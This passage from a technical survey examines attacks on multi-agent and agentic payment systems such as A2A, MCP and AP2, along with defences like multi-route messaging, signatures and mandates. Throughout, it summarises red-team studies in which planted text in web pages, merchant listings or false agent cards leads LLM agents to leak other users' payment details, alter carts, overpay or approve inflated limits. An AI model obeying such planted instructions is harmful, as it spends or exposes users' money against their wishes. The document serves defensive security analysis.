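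These experiments assume that the attacker can already intercept and alter messages between agents. They measure how readily agents act on altered messages, and don't show that anyone can break TLS. A router or gateway has this access from the start.

The success rate also depends heavily on the set-up. *SAIGuard* (2026) reports that intercepting and changing messages succeeded only 14% of the time against undefended teams answering multiple-choice questions, mostly with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. In *MIRROR*, Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the attack from its published description and found that newer models were vulnerable too. When MetaGPT used Gemini 2.5 Pro, the attack succeeded in 90% of cases on one set of programming tasks and 100% on another. With Camel, the rate on multiple-choice questions ranged from 1.4% to 89.8%, depending on how the agents were connected.

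### Sending a message by several routes

MIRROR, the defence that Lun and colleagues propose, sends each message by several routes and lets the recipient compare them. In their tests there were five. Three routes carry the full message and its hash, a short fingerprint. The other two carry only the hash. The recipient accepts the message if

C > k / 2

where k is the number of routes and C is the number that report the same hash. An attacker who controls two of the five routes can send a false message with a matching hash, but he loses the vote. With three routes he wins it. In the tests his success rate was accordingly 0% with two routes and 100% with three.

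As Lun and colleagues acknowledge, this result follows from the design. In practice, security depends on whether an attacker could gain control of most routes at once. The tests can't show whether this is possible, because all the routes shared one underlying service. Five routes through a single company offer no protection against that company. If three companies carry two, two and one of the five routes, no single company controls a majority. But two of the companies may rent the same infrastructure from another company without the user knowing.

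The researchers compared MIRROR with a second language model that judges whether each message looks suspicious. The judge stopped nearly all the attacks on AutoGen and Camel, but it blocked up to 44.2% of harmless outputs. On MetaGPT, it stopped only some of the attacks and used 35 times as many tokens. MIRROR needed no extra tokens, but it has to send several copies of each message.

### Signing the message

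Signing a message seems simpler than using five routes. If the manager's agent signs "20 kilograms, at most $30", a gateway that raises the limit to $300 can't produce a matching signature. Lun and colleagues object that agents would have to store and replace private keys, and that agent software tends to leak information. These are real drawbacks, but ordinary code can hold the key and do the signing without exposing the key to the language model.

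*Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, 2026) applies the idea to routers. The model provider signs the parts of a response that the agent will act on, and a small program on the user's machine checks the signature before the agent acts. In tests, this method rejected every altered response and no genuine ones, and added less than 0.02% to the response time. But it requires the provider's cooperation, and Liu and colleagues found in April 2026 that no provider enforced such a check.

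In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured what a signature adds when agents hand work to one another. One agent read a user's request and listed its requirements. Two others proposed settings, and a fourth combined their proposals into a decision. Ordinary code then checked the decision against the list. In one test, an intermediary rewrote a requirement before the other agents received it.

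With the small model Qwen3-8B and an unsigned list, the team's decisions broke the user's requirements in 79.2% of 48 tasks. The checking code didn't help much because it compared the decisions with the forged list. With a signed list, the team made no such decisions, but it also completed no tasks correctly and refused to act in 97.9% of them. The team could use the signature to detect the change but not to restore the original list, so an attacker could still stop the work. MIRROR can recover the original message as long as most of its routes are free of tampering.

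### A false message from an authorised sender

Signing protects a message only from the moment of signing. Chen and colleagues tested this by planting one hostile line that reached the first agent before it signed its list. Decisions that broke the user's requirements became more common with all three models in the main study:

| Model | Signed list, no attack | Signed list, hostile line planted first |
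|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% |

In every bad decision under this attack, the list was already wrong when the agent signed it. The middle column shows that an agent can also misstate a request when no one is attacking it. These models are small, and a stronger one might copy the requirements more accurately. The researchers' pre-signing checks blocked all the bad decisions caused by the planted line, but they also refused between 11.1% and 45.8% of harmless requests, depending on the model. These results are a best case because the researchers derived the checks' word lists from the same fixed attack texts.

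A dishonest company can also sign its own false claims. Kong and colleagues note that authentication can stop an interceptor from impersonating an agent, but it can't stop a genuine agent from exaggerating its abilities. The manager's agent faces this problem when it looks for a purchasing agent, because under A2A it relies on Agent Cards that the agents' owners write.

*An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent with a false card would be given tasks. The researchers took the agent-selection code from a sample A2A system, copied the card of an airline-ticket agent and gave the copy a different address. GPT-4o and Gemini Pro then chose an agent for each of 106 flight bookings.

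| Difference between the two ticket agents' cards | Result |
|---|---|
| The false card had a name three times as long | The models chose the shorter name 96.7% of the time |
| The false card repeated its description three times | The models chose the longer description 89.6% of the time |
| One description was positive and one negative | The models chose the positive one about 98% of the time |
| Both descriptions had a similar tone | The models chose the slightly more positive one 84% of the time |

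The longer name therefore failed as an attack, but the longer description worked well even though it added no new information. The 98% figure is less worrying than it looks, since an honest company wouldn't describe its own agent negatively. The experiment also tested only the choice of agent, not whether a false agent could complete a booking. Both models are now old.

If the false agent won the job, it could pass the request to the real ticket agent and return the real answers. It would be an ordinary man in the middle, except that the client had chosen it. TLS and a valid signature on its agent card would both confirm that the client had reached the agent it chose.

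Most of the other multi-agent tests by Qiao and colleagues had only three to five runs each, and their results were mixed. In a group chat, one agent gave away a secret once, but the other agents didn't repeat it. In an A2A system, a single request never obtained a secret key in five runs, but repeating it up to 15 times succeeded in three of five. The researchers ran 50 trials of each attack on a single agent with instructions hidden in a web page. Without safeguards, these attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time. Prescribing a specific response step cut that to 4% or less. Carefully written instructions can therefore help, though the test covered only one agent and one kind of page.

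### Which protocols check what

Whether an agent can detect interception or alteration depends partly on its protocol. In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn the A2A specification into a formal model, then searched it for attacks that work even when everyone follows the specification. Human experts confirmed 11 such attacks. In *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) modelled five protocols, tested the software that implements them, and found that none of the five passed every check.

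The table combines their findings with those of Anbiaee and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and *AgentRFC* (2026). It includes the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), an open standard for agents that find each other without a central authority.

| | MCP | A2A | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticates the sender | Supports OAuth since March 2025, with gaps in how it ties identity to a party | Yes, but only the previous agent in the chain | Yes, with decentralised identifiers |
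| Protects the message beyond one hop | Gap in the specification | No integrity field for messages | Yes, with end-to-end encryption |
| Verifies what a client discovers | Clients rely on names and descriptions | Optional signature on the card, no check of skills | Agents declare their own abilities |
| Version examined | Developer kit 1.26.0 | Specification 1.0.0, developer kit 0.3.25 | Developer kit 0.7.2 |

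ANP has the strongest protection for messages, but Zheng and colleagues still found gaps in how it obtains consent and keeps records. The MCP results predate that protocol's July 2026 version. A2A has also changed, as *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) dates its version 1.0.1 to May.

Zheng and colleagues give A2A a passing result on "capability attestation", whereas Lotfi and colleagues find that it has no way to verify an agent's skills. Zheng and colleagues tested a developer kit from before version 1.0, and the two groups may also mean different things by capability attestation. Lotfi and colleagues have the better case for a client, because a signature on a card shows who published it, not whether the agent has the skills the card lists.

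Because A2A authenticates only the previous agent, a dishonest agent in a longer chain can obtain a login meant for another agent. Suppose the purchasing agent is dishonest and passes the flour order to a third agent, which needs a login to one of the restaurant's accounts. The request for the login travels back along the chain with no record of who made it, so the manager sees it come from her own agent, which she trusts. If she supplies the login, the purchasing agent can keep it and reuse it.

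Signing each message between neighbours wouldn't fix this, because every agent in the chain is the genuine sender of its own messages. Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed record that names the original user and every agent in the chain, together with credentials that only the intended recipient can use. They reported the problem to A2A's maintainers, who are working with them on a fix. Until the problem is fixed, the manager may be giving access to a company she has never heard of.

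## Binding a user's approval to one payment

In the flour order, the dishonest purchasing agent can reuse the manager's login because the login works for whoever has it. Such a credential is called a bearer token. Ordinary OAuth access tokens are bearer tokens, and the card details that people type into online shops effectively are too.

A key-bound token contains a public key and works only with the matching private key, which the owner never sends to anyone. An agent could use one like this:

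1. The shop sends the agent a fresh random number.
2. The agent signs that number and the shop's name with its private key.
3. The shop checks the signature against the public key in the token, and checks that the name is its own.

Somebody who copies the token can't produce the signature. Including the shop's name prevents a relay because the agent's software, unlike a bank card, can check which shop it has connected to. Without the name, a dishonest shop could commit mafia fraud by forwarding another shop's random number to the agent, collecting the signature and posing as the agent at the other shop.

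Bearer tokens become riskier as services pass them along. If the manager's agent gives one to the purchasing agent, which gives it to a delivery company's agent, any of the three can place orders, and the shop can't tell which one did. Copies also end up in unintended places, such as debugging logs. Lan and colleagues point out in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* that someone with access to a company's logs could collect valid payment approvals from them.

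*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) argues that each handover should narrow the permissions, so that no agent further down the chain can do more than the user allowed. A bearer token passed on unchanged gives every holder the same permissions. The paper cites figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys, secret strings that also work for any holder, and that only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities.

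### AP2's roles and mandates

Google's AP2 ties the user's approval to particular keys and purchases. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* divides the work among five roles:

- **The shopping agent** finds the goods, fills the cart and carries out the purchase.
- **The merchant** sells the goods and signs the checkout.
- **The credential provider**, such as a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment.
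- **The merchant payment processor** handles the charge.
- **The trusted surface** is the screen on which the user reads and approves what she is authorising.

One company may play several of these roles. The documentation assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it requires ordinary code, not a language model, to do all the checking.

The user's approval consists of two mandates. The checkout mandate authorises the purchase of certain goods and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate authorises the charge and goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network. Either mandate can be open, setting limits for a purchase the agent has yet to find, or closed, covering one finished purchase.

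| | Open mandate | Closed mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Acceptable products, quantities and merchants | The checkout that the merchant signed |
| Payment | Limits on price, payee, payment method and date | The payee, exact amount and payment method |

A shared hash holds the two closed mandates together. The merchant signs the checkout, which lists the goods and prices, and each closed mandate contains the signed checkout's hash, or fingerprint, under a different name:

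checkout_hash = transaction_id = H(signed checkout)

H is the hash function, by default SHA-256. If anyone changes the price by even a cent, the hash changes, so the mandates no longer match the checkout. The payment companies can therefore confirm that a charge belongs to a particular checkout without seeing what is in it.

An outsider might try to work out what someone bought by hashing likely shopping carts until one matched. To prevent this, AP2 requires merchants to use a type of signature that includes randomness. The documentation for UCP, a shopping protocol that works with AP2, repeats this requirement in *AP2 Mandates*.

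### A purchase with the user present

Suppose the manager is at her laptop and the mill offers 20 kilograms of flour for $28. To keep things simple, her own agent deals with the mill directly:

1. The agent fills a cart at the mill's shop, and the mill signs the checkout.
2. The agent asks the credential provider which cards she can use, and selects one.
3. The agent drafts both closed mandates and sends them to the trusted surface, which displays the purchase and the price.
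4. The manager approves with her fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the mandates.
5. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token for this purchase only.
6. The agent gives the mill the token and the checkout mandate. The mill compares the fingerprint with its current cart.
7. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout and takes the payment. The mill and the processor each return a signed receipt.

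Alice had no display like the one in step 3 in Drimer and Murdoch's restaurant example, where the only screen she could read belonged to the waiter. If a criminal tried to slip a jeweller's checkout into an AP2 purchase, the customer's own trusted surface should show her a diamond and a price of $2,000. This display does roughly what the proposed "electronic attorney" would have done for a card.

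The user would still have to read the screen, and the screen would have to show the payment accurately. Aviv and colleagues assume only that the trusted surface doesn't run on a language model. They list accurate display as a requirement that a real system might fail to meet.

AP2 allows the "user's signature" to be made in two ways. The user can sign with a digital credential from an outside issuer, or the company that provides the agent can sign for her after obtaining her consent on its own screen. The second arrangement is simpler to set up, but every merchant and credential provider then has to decide which agent companies to trust. AP2 forbids these companies from letting the agent access the signing key.

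### A purchase while the user is away

The manager might instead go to bed after asking her agent to buy the flour when the price falls below $25. Many people would hesitate to do this. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise payments.

Before she leaves, the manager approves two open mandates on the trusted surface. They specify which flour the agent may buy, in what quantity, from which merchants and at what price. They also include an expiry time and the agent's public key.

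When the mill cuts its price, the agent fills a cart and the mill signs the checkout as before. This time the agent signs the closed mandates with its own private key. Each closed mandate includes a hash of the open mandate behind it, so nobody can later pair it with a more generous one. The credential provider receives the open and closed payment mandates, the mill receives the two checkout mandates, and each checks that the purchase is within the manager's limits. Either must refuse if its software doesn't recognise one of the limits. The mill can also ask that the manager approve the finished purchase herself.

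In the documentation's example, a user allows an agent to buy one pair of gold sneakers from one shop for up to $200. The open mandates expire after an hour, and the agent finds the sneakers for $199.

Limits like these work only if everyone reads them the same way. The AP2 documentation defines the maximum price as a whole number of cents but gives 100.50 as an example. One program might read that as about a hundred dollars and another as about one dollar. This looks like a slip and is easy to correct, but a similar error in a real system could turn a $30 limit into a $3,000 one.

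AP2's current specification doesn't cover the manager's agent handing the job to a purchasing agent, though it describes passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another as possible in principle. The purchasing agent can look for offers, but it can't use the manager's open mandates because it lacks her agent's private key. This is inconvenient for the manager, but it prevents the misuse that a bearer token would allow.

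### Reuse and redirection in version 0.1

AP2's first version, announced in September 2025, was less specific about who had to check what. It had a cart mandate for purchases the user approved on the spot and an intent mandate for purchases made in her absence, though it still listed support for the second kind of purchase as future work. In February 2026, Lan and colleagues at eBay described two ways to misuse a valid mandate from this version.

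A signed mandate can be reused in two ways, and its signature is valid in both. The simpler way is to submit it again in the same context, to the same merchant before it expires. This can happen by accident, because software that gets no answer to a request will often send it again, and a system that doesn't check for duplicates could charge the user twice. The other way is redirection, in which someone submits a mandate meant for one merchant or task for a different one.

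Lan and colleagues proposed a verifier, a program that sits in front of the merchant or payment company and makes two extra checks. The check against redirection uses a context hash:

H_ctx = SHA-256(task ‖ agent ‖ merchant ‖ scope)

The mandate contains this value under its signature. When a request arrives, the verifier recomputes the value from the actual agent, merchant and task, and rejects the request if the result differs from the signed value. Each mandate also contains a single-use number to prevent reuse. The verifier records the number on first receipt and rejects any later request with the same one. It has to look up and record the number in a single step, because otherwise two copies that arrived together could both be accepted.

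In the tests, a baseline verifier that checked only signatures and expiry times stopped none of the attacks. A verifier that also checked the single-use number and the context hash stopped all of them and rejected no legitimate requests. The single-use number alone stopped reuse in the same context but not redirection, and the context hash alone did the reverse. Verification took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions a second. Most of that time went on checking the signature, which any verifier must do, and the two extra checks took only about 1.2 milliseconds.

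Lan and colleagues ran a simulation with a mock merchant and built the baseline themselves, leaving out exactly the two checks they wanted to evaluate. The scores of 0% and 100% therefore follow from the design and don't measure how often attacks would succeed against a real payment company. The baseline may also be too weak. A version 0.1 cart mandate already contained the payee and the exact amount, so a merchant who read it could have noticed that it was for another payee. Their better argument is that version 0.1 didn't require anyone to make that comparison or to remember which mandates had already been used.

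The test also provides little evidence about mandates that last for hours. The proposed verifier stores each number for 60 seconds and rejects older mandates, but an agent waiting for a price to fall needs an approval that lasts much longer. Memory shouldn't be an obstacle. The ten-second test filled about 12 megabytes, so an hour at the same rate would take roughly 4 gigabytes, which an ordinary server can hold.

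### What version 0.2 requires

Google released version 0.2 in April 2026 and donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. The new version introduced the open and closed mandates and added full support for purchases in the user's absence. It was still the current version in August. It deals with each kind of misuse as follows:

| Misuse | Protection in version 0.2 |
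|---|---|
| Using a stolen payment mandate for another purchase | The mandate must refer to its own checkout |
| Using a checkout mandate for a different cart | The merchant must compare the fingerprint with its latest checkout |
| Using somebody else's open mandate | The open mandate must contain the agent's public key |
| Pairing a closed mandate with the wrong open one | The closed mandate must contain a hash of the right one |
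| Using one open mandate for several purchases | The agent must not sign again unless it has a receipt rejecting its last attempt; payment companies may refuse overlapping mandates |

Redirection is difficult because the merchant and the payment companies must now make the comparisons that were optional in version 0.1. Repeated use of an open mandate is a less settled problem, because preventing it is mainly the duty of the shopping agent, which the same document treats as a potential attacker. The companies that could catch a dishonest agent "may" refuse its extra mandates but don't have to.

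AP2 suggests a partial remedy in which the agent's developer keeps the private key in ordinary code that checks each closed mandate before signing it. A manipulated language model could then request a second purchase but couldn't sign for it. This should work well if the developer builds it properly, but a bank can't easily check that. A record kept by the credential provider, similar to what Lan and colleagues proposed, would protect the user even from a badly built agent. Aviv and colleagues likewise make whoever verifies the mandates responsible for refusing reused ones.

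### Visa's and Mastercard's schemes

A merchant also needs to know whether to deal with the agent sending a request. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* mainly addresses this. The agent signs its requests to the merchant's website, and the signature comes with timestamps and a session identifier. The signature is also tied to the merchant's web domain and to what the agent is doing there, such as browsing or paying.

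Under Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications*, the merchant rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature against it. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, the merchant, or a company that runs part of its website, does this check using Visa's registry of approved agents. The protocol builds on an existing web standard so that merchants have to change little.

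Visa writes that the signature lets a merchant "prevent relays or replays". This is reasonable for replays if the merchant rejects old timestamps and remembers recent sessions. Relays are harder to prevent. A request signed for the mill's website fails at any other shop, which rules out the mafia fraud between two shops. But the merchant can't tell from a timestamp whether somebody promptly forwarded the request to the right shop, just as a terminal can't detect a relayed card by using a random number.

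Visa and Mastercard also use the word "intent" differently. In VentureBeat's account of Visa's protocol, "agent intent" indicates that a trusted agent is trying to look up product details or buy something. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent scheme concerns what the user wanted. The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google*, which summarises the press release, describes a tamper-resistant record that links the user's identity, what she authorised and what the agent did. Consumers, merchants and card issuers can consult it. Mastercard designed the scheme to fit with AP2 and to work with other protocols.

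The two schemes therefore complement each other. Visa's signature could show the mill that a recognised agent is at its website, and Mastercard's record could show that the manager had authorised the agent to buy flour. The record matters most when the agent acts long after it was instructed. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* notes that this delay may be hours or days, and contrasts it with a tapped card, where "intent is clear". But a tap doesn't always prove intent, since the commuter's bank also sees what looks like an ordinary tap when the card is relayed.

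It isn't yet clear which of these designs merchants will have to support. The FIDO Alliance (2026) is developing common standards that draw on both AP2 and Verifiable Intent. McConvey (2026) reported in September that Ant International, Visa and Mastercard were trying to make their agentic protocols work together.

### Keeping track of a budget

Tying an approval to a single purchase doesn't help much when the user has approved a series of purchases. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a consumer who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. The first three purchases fit the budget, but a fourth takes the total over $300. The payment credential is still valid, and the merchant has done nothing wrong.

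AP2 has budget limits, and whoever checks one has to add up the earlier payments. This is easy if all the payments go through one credential provider that keeps a record, but harder if several companies each see only part of the spending.

EMVCo, the consortium behind the card standard, has proposed a shared record of what a consumer authorised. Its draft framework for agent payments describes "Intent Services", with which the companies involved in a payment could register the authorisation, look it up and update it over time. EMVCo presents this as an addition to signed records such as Verifiable Intent, which can't include details that aren't yet known. A signature made on the first of the month, for example, can't contain the total for the thirtieth. However, a shared record would reduce privacy by putting more of a consumer's habits in one place, whereas AP2 is meant to show each company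 only the details it needs. Payments might also stall whenever the record was unavailable.

### What a thief can do with a captured approval

Binding limits what a stolen approval is worth. If AP2's rules are followed by everyone involved, the differences look like this:

| What the thief has | What he can do with it |
|---|---|
| A bearer token | Anything it permits, until it expires or someone cancels it |
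| An open mandate | Nothing, because he can't sign for the agent |
| A closed payment mandate | At most, pay for the purchase that the user or her agent already approved |
| An open mandate and the agent's private key | Make a purchase within the user's limits before the mandate expires |

A thief with the manager's closed payment mandate can't spend it at another shop, because its fingerprint is tied to the mill's checkout. He also can't make the mill charge her twice if the mill or the payment company tracks completed purchases. Forwarding the mandate live to the mill would only pay for her flour. The commuter's card offers less protection, because the thieves choose the purchase and the card supplies a fresh proof for it. AP2's payment mandate also includes the payee, which Visa's card cryptogram leaves out.

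The last row of the table also describes an agent that someone has manipulated before it signs. Such an agent already has the key and the mandate, so binding can only keep the damage within the user's limits.

Binding also does not protect anything the parties leave out of the signed checkout. Under AP2, the shopping protocol determines what a checkout contains. The example in AP2's documentation includes the goods, the price and the merchant but no delivery address, although version 0.1 listed the destination among the details in a cart mandate. The attack on expired cards exploited the same kind of gap. A merchant can avoid the problem by including the address in the checkout before signing it, so that any later change to the address also changes the fingerprint.

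## Why an agent's valid signature does not show what the user intended

Suppose the mill falsely states on its website that its cheaper flour is out of stock, and the restaurant manager's agent buys a more expensive kind for $29. The price is below her $30 limit, her mandate covers either kind, and all the signatures are valid. Nobody stole a key or altered a message, but she paid more than she needed to because her agent relied on the mill's false claim.

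The general argument has four premises:

1. A bank card applies a fixed procedure to the data that a terminal sends it. It doesn't choose what to buy.
2. An agent does choose, by interpreting the user's request along with text from shops, websites and tools.
3. Whoever writes some of that text can influence the choice, and so change what the agent signs or what it asks the user to sign.
4. A signature shows which key signed, attestation shows which machine and software ran, and connection binding shows that this evidence belongs to this connection. None of them shows why the agent chose as it did.

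If the premises hold, a purchase can pass all of these checks and still not be what the user wanted.

A terminal can in principle detect a relayed card by timing its reply, because the card is in one place. A shop can't test a user's intent this way, because intent has no physical location. It can only check what the user has said or approved, which is always incomplete. The manager asked for 20 kilograms of flour for no more than $30, but she didn't mention a brand or a sell-by date, and she may not have had a view on either until the sacks arrived.

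Under the AP2 specification, the shopping agent drafts the mandates after it has worked out what the user wants. The specification treats how the agent works this out as out of scope.

### A $50 limit that becomes $80

Aviv and colleagues listed 48 threats to version 0.2 of AP2 and scored each threat for whichever of five system designs it applies to. The simplest design has one agent on each side of the sale. The others add separate tool servers, use teams of agents, put a marketplace in front of many sellers, or let buyer and seller share a tool server.

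Each score averages two numbers out of ten, one for the severity of the flaw and one for how far features such as an agent's autonomy make it worse. The researchers then take off 3% because the attacks exist only as demonstrations. For text that misleads an agent before anyone signs, the sum is

(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 ≈ 7.2

which is just above the threshold of 7 for a "high" rating. Eight of the 48 threats reached that threshold in at least one design. When eight outside raters scored a sample of the threats, their answers led to the same band in 111 of 120 ratings. This shows that people apply the scoring rules alike, and says little about how common the attacks would be. The researchers demonstrated all eight high-rated threats in their own test system.

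Only two of those eight belong to the family of threats in which an attacker manipulates the meaning of a transaction. The others include a wallet provider that mixes up different merchants' records, and a shopping agent that accepts a lookalike address and falls back to AP2's first version. Stricter checks in ordinary code should fix both.

The researchers' camera example is harder to fix. A user asks her agent to buy one camera for no more than $50 while she is away. The agent is really a team, and one member, the consent sub-agent, compares each proposed mandate with her request. It must raise an alarm if an amount exceeds her limit or a restriction is missing. The purchase then goes wrong in stages:

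1. A software update rewrites the consent sub-agent's instructions. It now accepts departures from the request that the circumstances seem to justify.
2. The merchant's catalogue explains that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and that the payee will become clear at checkout.
3. The merchant's quotation tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and no payee. The agent's software turns this into an open mandate with an $80 maximum and no restriction on who receives the money.
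4. The consent sub-agent accepts the merchant's explanation and raises no alarm.
5. The trusted surface presents the higher maximum and the missing payee as room for adjustment at checkout. She approves.
6. The merchant charges $80 for the same camera, and the agent signs.

The failure was in the consent sub-agent's comparison of $80 with $50. The later checks worked as designed, but they compared the purchase with a mandate that already allowed $80. The merchant didn't have to cause the faulty update, since it could exploit a change the agent's developer had made for other reasons.

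Aviv and colleagues propose a fix for each weakness. A fixed rule outside the language model should determine when to raise the alarm, and the developer should track every change to a sub-agent's instructions. Catalogue text should keep a label showing its source, so that it can be used to report a price but not to justify a higher limit. The trusted surface should display the exact maximum, flag a missing payee, and reject any maximum above the user's limit.

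These fixes should work for the camera, provided the trusted surface gets the $50 figure directly from the user. If the agent passes the figure on, it can get it wrong. The fixes would help less with a request for "a good camera for a beginner", because ordinary code can compare two prices but can't judge whether a camera suits a beginner.

The demonstration shows that the sequence can happen in one plausible design, but not how often it would. The sequence may also be hard to spot in advance. The researchers built a scanner that inspects an AP2 system for the threats on their list. It found misleading text in the marketplace and shared-server designs but missed it in the design with teams of agents, the kind the camera example uses.

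### How easily a merchant's text changes the choice

In the shoe experiment by Debi and colleagues, a planted instruction put the merchant's product first every time, which gave early evidence for the third premise. In their other test, a malicious user tried to obtain another customer's data and succeeded in two trials and partly succeeded in three more. All 30 trials used one model, and the shopping task was always the same.

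*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) reports larger tests on Google's sample software for AP2 version 0.2. In its version of the data theft, the user is honest and the merchant plants the text.

| What the merchant's text made the agent do | How often it worked |
|---|---|
| Request another user's payment details | 90% of 50 trials |
| Build a cart that didn't match the listing | 56% of 50 trials |
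| Recommend the dearer of two products | 73.3% of 90 trials |

The text in the first two rows contained an instruction to the agent. The text in the third only made a false claim, such as that the merchant no longer sold the cheaper product. The researchers reworded the instructions over three rounds to make them more effective, raising the first rate from 32% to 90%. The figures therefore show what a persistent attacker might achieve against small, cheap models, not what a typical dishonest merchant would.

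The false fact is the closest to the mill's claim about its flour, and it leaves the least trace because the cart contains a real product at the listed price. Louck and colleagues' checks, which compare a cart with the merchant's listing, caught every kind of tampering they were designed to catch. They rejected none of the 68 carts that resulted from a false fact, because nothing in those carts was inconsistent with the listing.

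How often an agent acted on the false claim depended heavily on its model. All seventeen Google models in the test acted on it, at rates from 23.3% to 73.3%, and the larger Pro models were no safer than the small ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 acted on it 41.1% of the time, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did so only 1.2% of the time. Opus 5 tended to ask the merchant whether the cheaper product was really unavailable, or to suggest a third option.

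The assistant's response also depended on how the text arrived. Google's consumer assistant rejected a false claim in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat, but followed the same sentence in all twelve trials when it appeared on a web page the assistant read. Without the sentence, the page never changed the recommendation. Twelve trials are too few for a precise rate, but the results suggest that the assistant's defences covered what the user typed and not what the assistant read while shopping.

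So the risk in the third premise varies from model to model, and better training can reduce it. But the mill still can't tell from a signature whether the agent checked the claim or simply accepted it, because the signature is equally valid either way.

### Cards only approximated intent too

One objection is that card payments never proved intent. Hofmeier and colleagues treat the PIN and the card's nearness only as approximations of intent. The contrast in the first premise is also weaker than it looks, because a card signs data that somebody else supplies. The card sends the terminal a list of the data it needs, such as the amount, and computes its cryptogram over whatever it receives. Alice's card could therefore authorise the purchase of a diamond while she was paying for lunch.

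But a card has much less of the user's intent to approximate, because the customer has already chosen the goods and only has to decide whether to pay this merchant this amount now. An attacker can influence the card only through a few fields with fixed meanings, so designers can go through them one by one and decide who must check each. An agent also decides what to buy, from whom and on what terms. Any sentence it reads could affect those decisions, and nobody can list all such sentences in advance.

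The objection is right that payment systems had no certainty about what customers wanted even before agents. But agents now do a part of the purchase that customers used to do themselves, and the payment system never needed evidence for that part.

### What a mandate adds

AP2's designers might answer that a mandate solves the problem by turning intent into a signed object. The first version of AP2 included the principle "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action". Under this principle, a merchant should be able to check a statement the user signed instead of guessing from a language model's output what the user wanted.

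This is an improvement. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* concedes that an agent may choose badly, but argues that the mandate's limits still strictly bound how bad the outcome can be.

Louck and colleagues tested two of these limits on carts that 27 models had produced after reading false claims. A list of permitted payees stopped all 634 payments to the wrong recipient, and a price limit stopped all 534 inflated prices. But the price limit accepted all 597 carts in which the merchant had added an unrequested item without changing the total. The limits also work only if they are set, and Google's sample agent for purchases with the user present left them empty.

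A merchant can verify that a purchase matches the limits. AP2's specification overstates this when it says the limits let the merchant verify that the purchase matches the user's intent. Whether the limits match that intent depends on how the agent drafted them and how carefully the user read them, and in the camera example both went wrong. Aviv and colleagues require merchants and payment companies to enforce the limits, but expressly don't assume that the limits represent what the user wanted.

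Even accurate limits leave most of the choice to the agent. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) gives the example of someone who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000. A hotel beside a motorway and one beside the sea might both fit that budget. The user has approved the budget, but not every choice the agent makes within it.

With a mandate, computers therefore check what the user signed, which they can do reliably, instead of what she wanted. The two will usually be close enough when she buys a bag of flour, but they can differ widely when she books a holiday.

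### Asking the user to check

If a mandate can't capture everything the user wants, she could review the final purchase before it goes through. But she might still miss the kind of problem in Louck and colleagues' test of false facts. An accurate screen would show her the more expensive flour at its correct price, and she would have no reason to object unless it also showed that a cheaper one was available.

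Under one proposed rule, if the user has stated no budget and the agent picks a product that costs more than the cheapest one that fits her request, it must ask her before proceeding. The rule flagged all 68 manipulated carts. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests in which the user wanted the more expensive product but hadn't stated a budget, though none of the 8 in which she had stated one.

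A stated budget seems to protect the user less than the researchers claim. They write that it removes the unnecessary questions without weakening the protection. But as they describe the rule, the agent doesn't need to ask about a purchase within the budget, so a merchant could still steer it to the most expensive product that fits. Under the manager's $30 limit, the agent could have bought the $29 flour without asking. The rule also doesn't protect against a merchant who promotes a poor product at the lowest price.

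Asking the user about every purchase would avoid these gaps, but the agent would save her much less work. The manager wanted it to buy flour while she slept, which it can't do if it has to wake her when the price falls. Frequent questions also make careless answers more likely, and Louck and colleagues acknowledge that their rule fails if people approve automatically. An attentive person can be wrong too, as the Dutch bank customers were when they held their cards to their phones.

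A compromise is to ask the user only about important choices. PYMNTS describes a new open standard, the Legal Context Protocol, that records the terms an agent accepts and blocks higher-risk choices until a person approves them. Something still has to decide which choices are high-risk. In the camera example, the consent sub-agent, a language model, did this badly. A fixed rule would be harder to mislead, but it can only use facts supplied in machine-readable form, such as the price, the payee or whether the user can cancel.

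None of these replies makes the signature proof of intent, but together they limit how far a signed purchase can differ from what the user intended. If the manager sets a tight price limit, names the merchant and checks the final cart, she would probably lose at most a few dollars on flour. The difference can be larger when she is away and has set only loose limits, which is also when an agent is most useful to her.

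### Four ways to end up with the wrong result

Similar harm can have quite different causes, and a defence against one may not affect the others. The flour order could go wrong in these ways:

| Case | Example | Does it need an attacker? | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged relay | An impostor passes on a genuine machine's attestation evidence, and the manager's software sends him her data | Yes, between the two parties | Binding the evidence to the connection; for a card, timing the reply |
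| Altered message | A gateway changes 20 kilograms to 200 | Usually, among those who handle the message | A signature that covers the quantity |
| Manipulated agent | The mill's false claim leads the agent to the dearer flour | Yes, but he only has to write text that the agent reads | Limits outside the model, a model that checks claims, the user's review |
| Honest misunderstanding | The manager wanted bread flour and the agent bought cake flour | No | Clearer instructions, the user's review |

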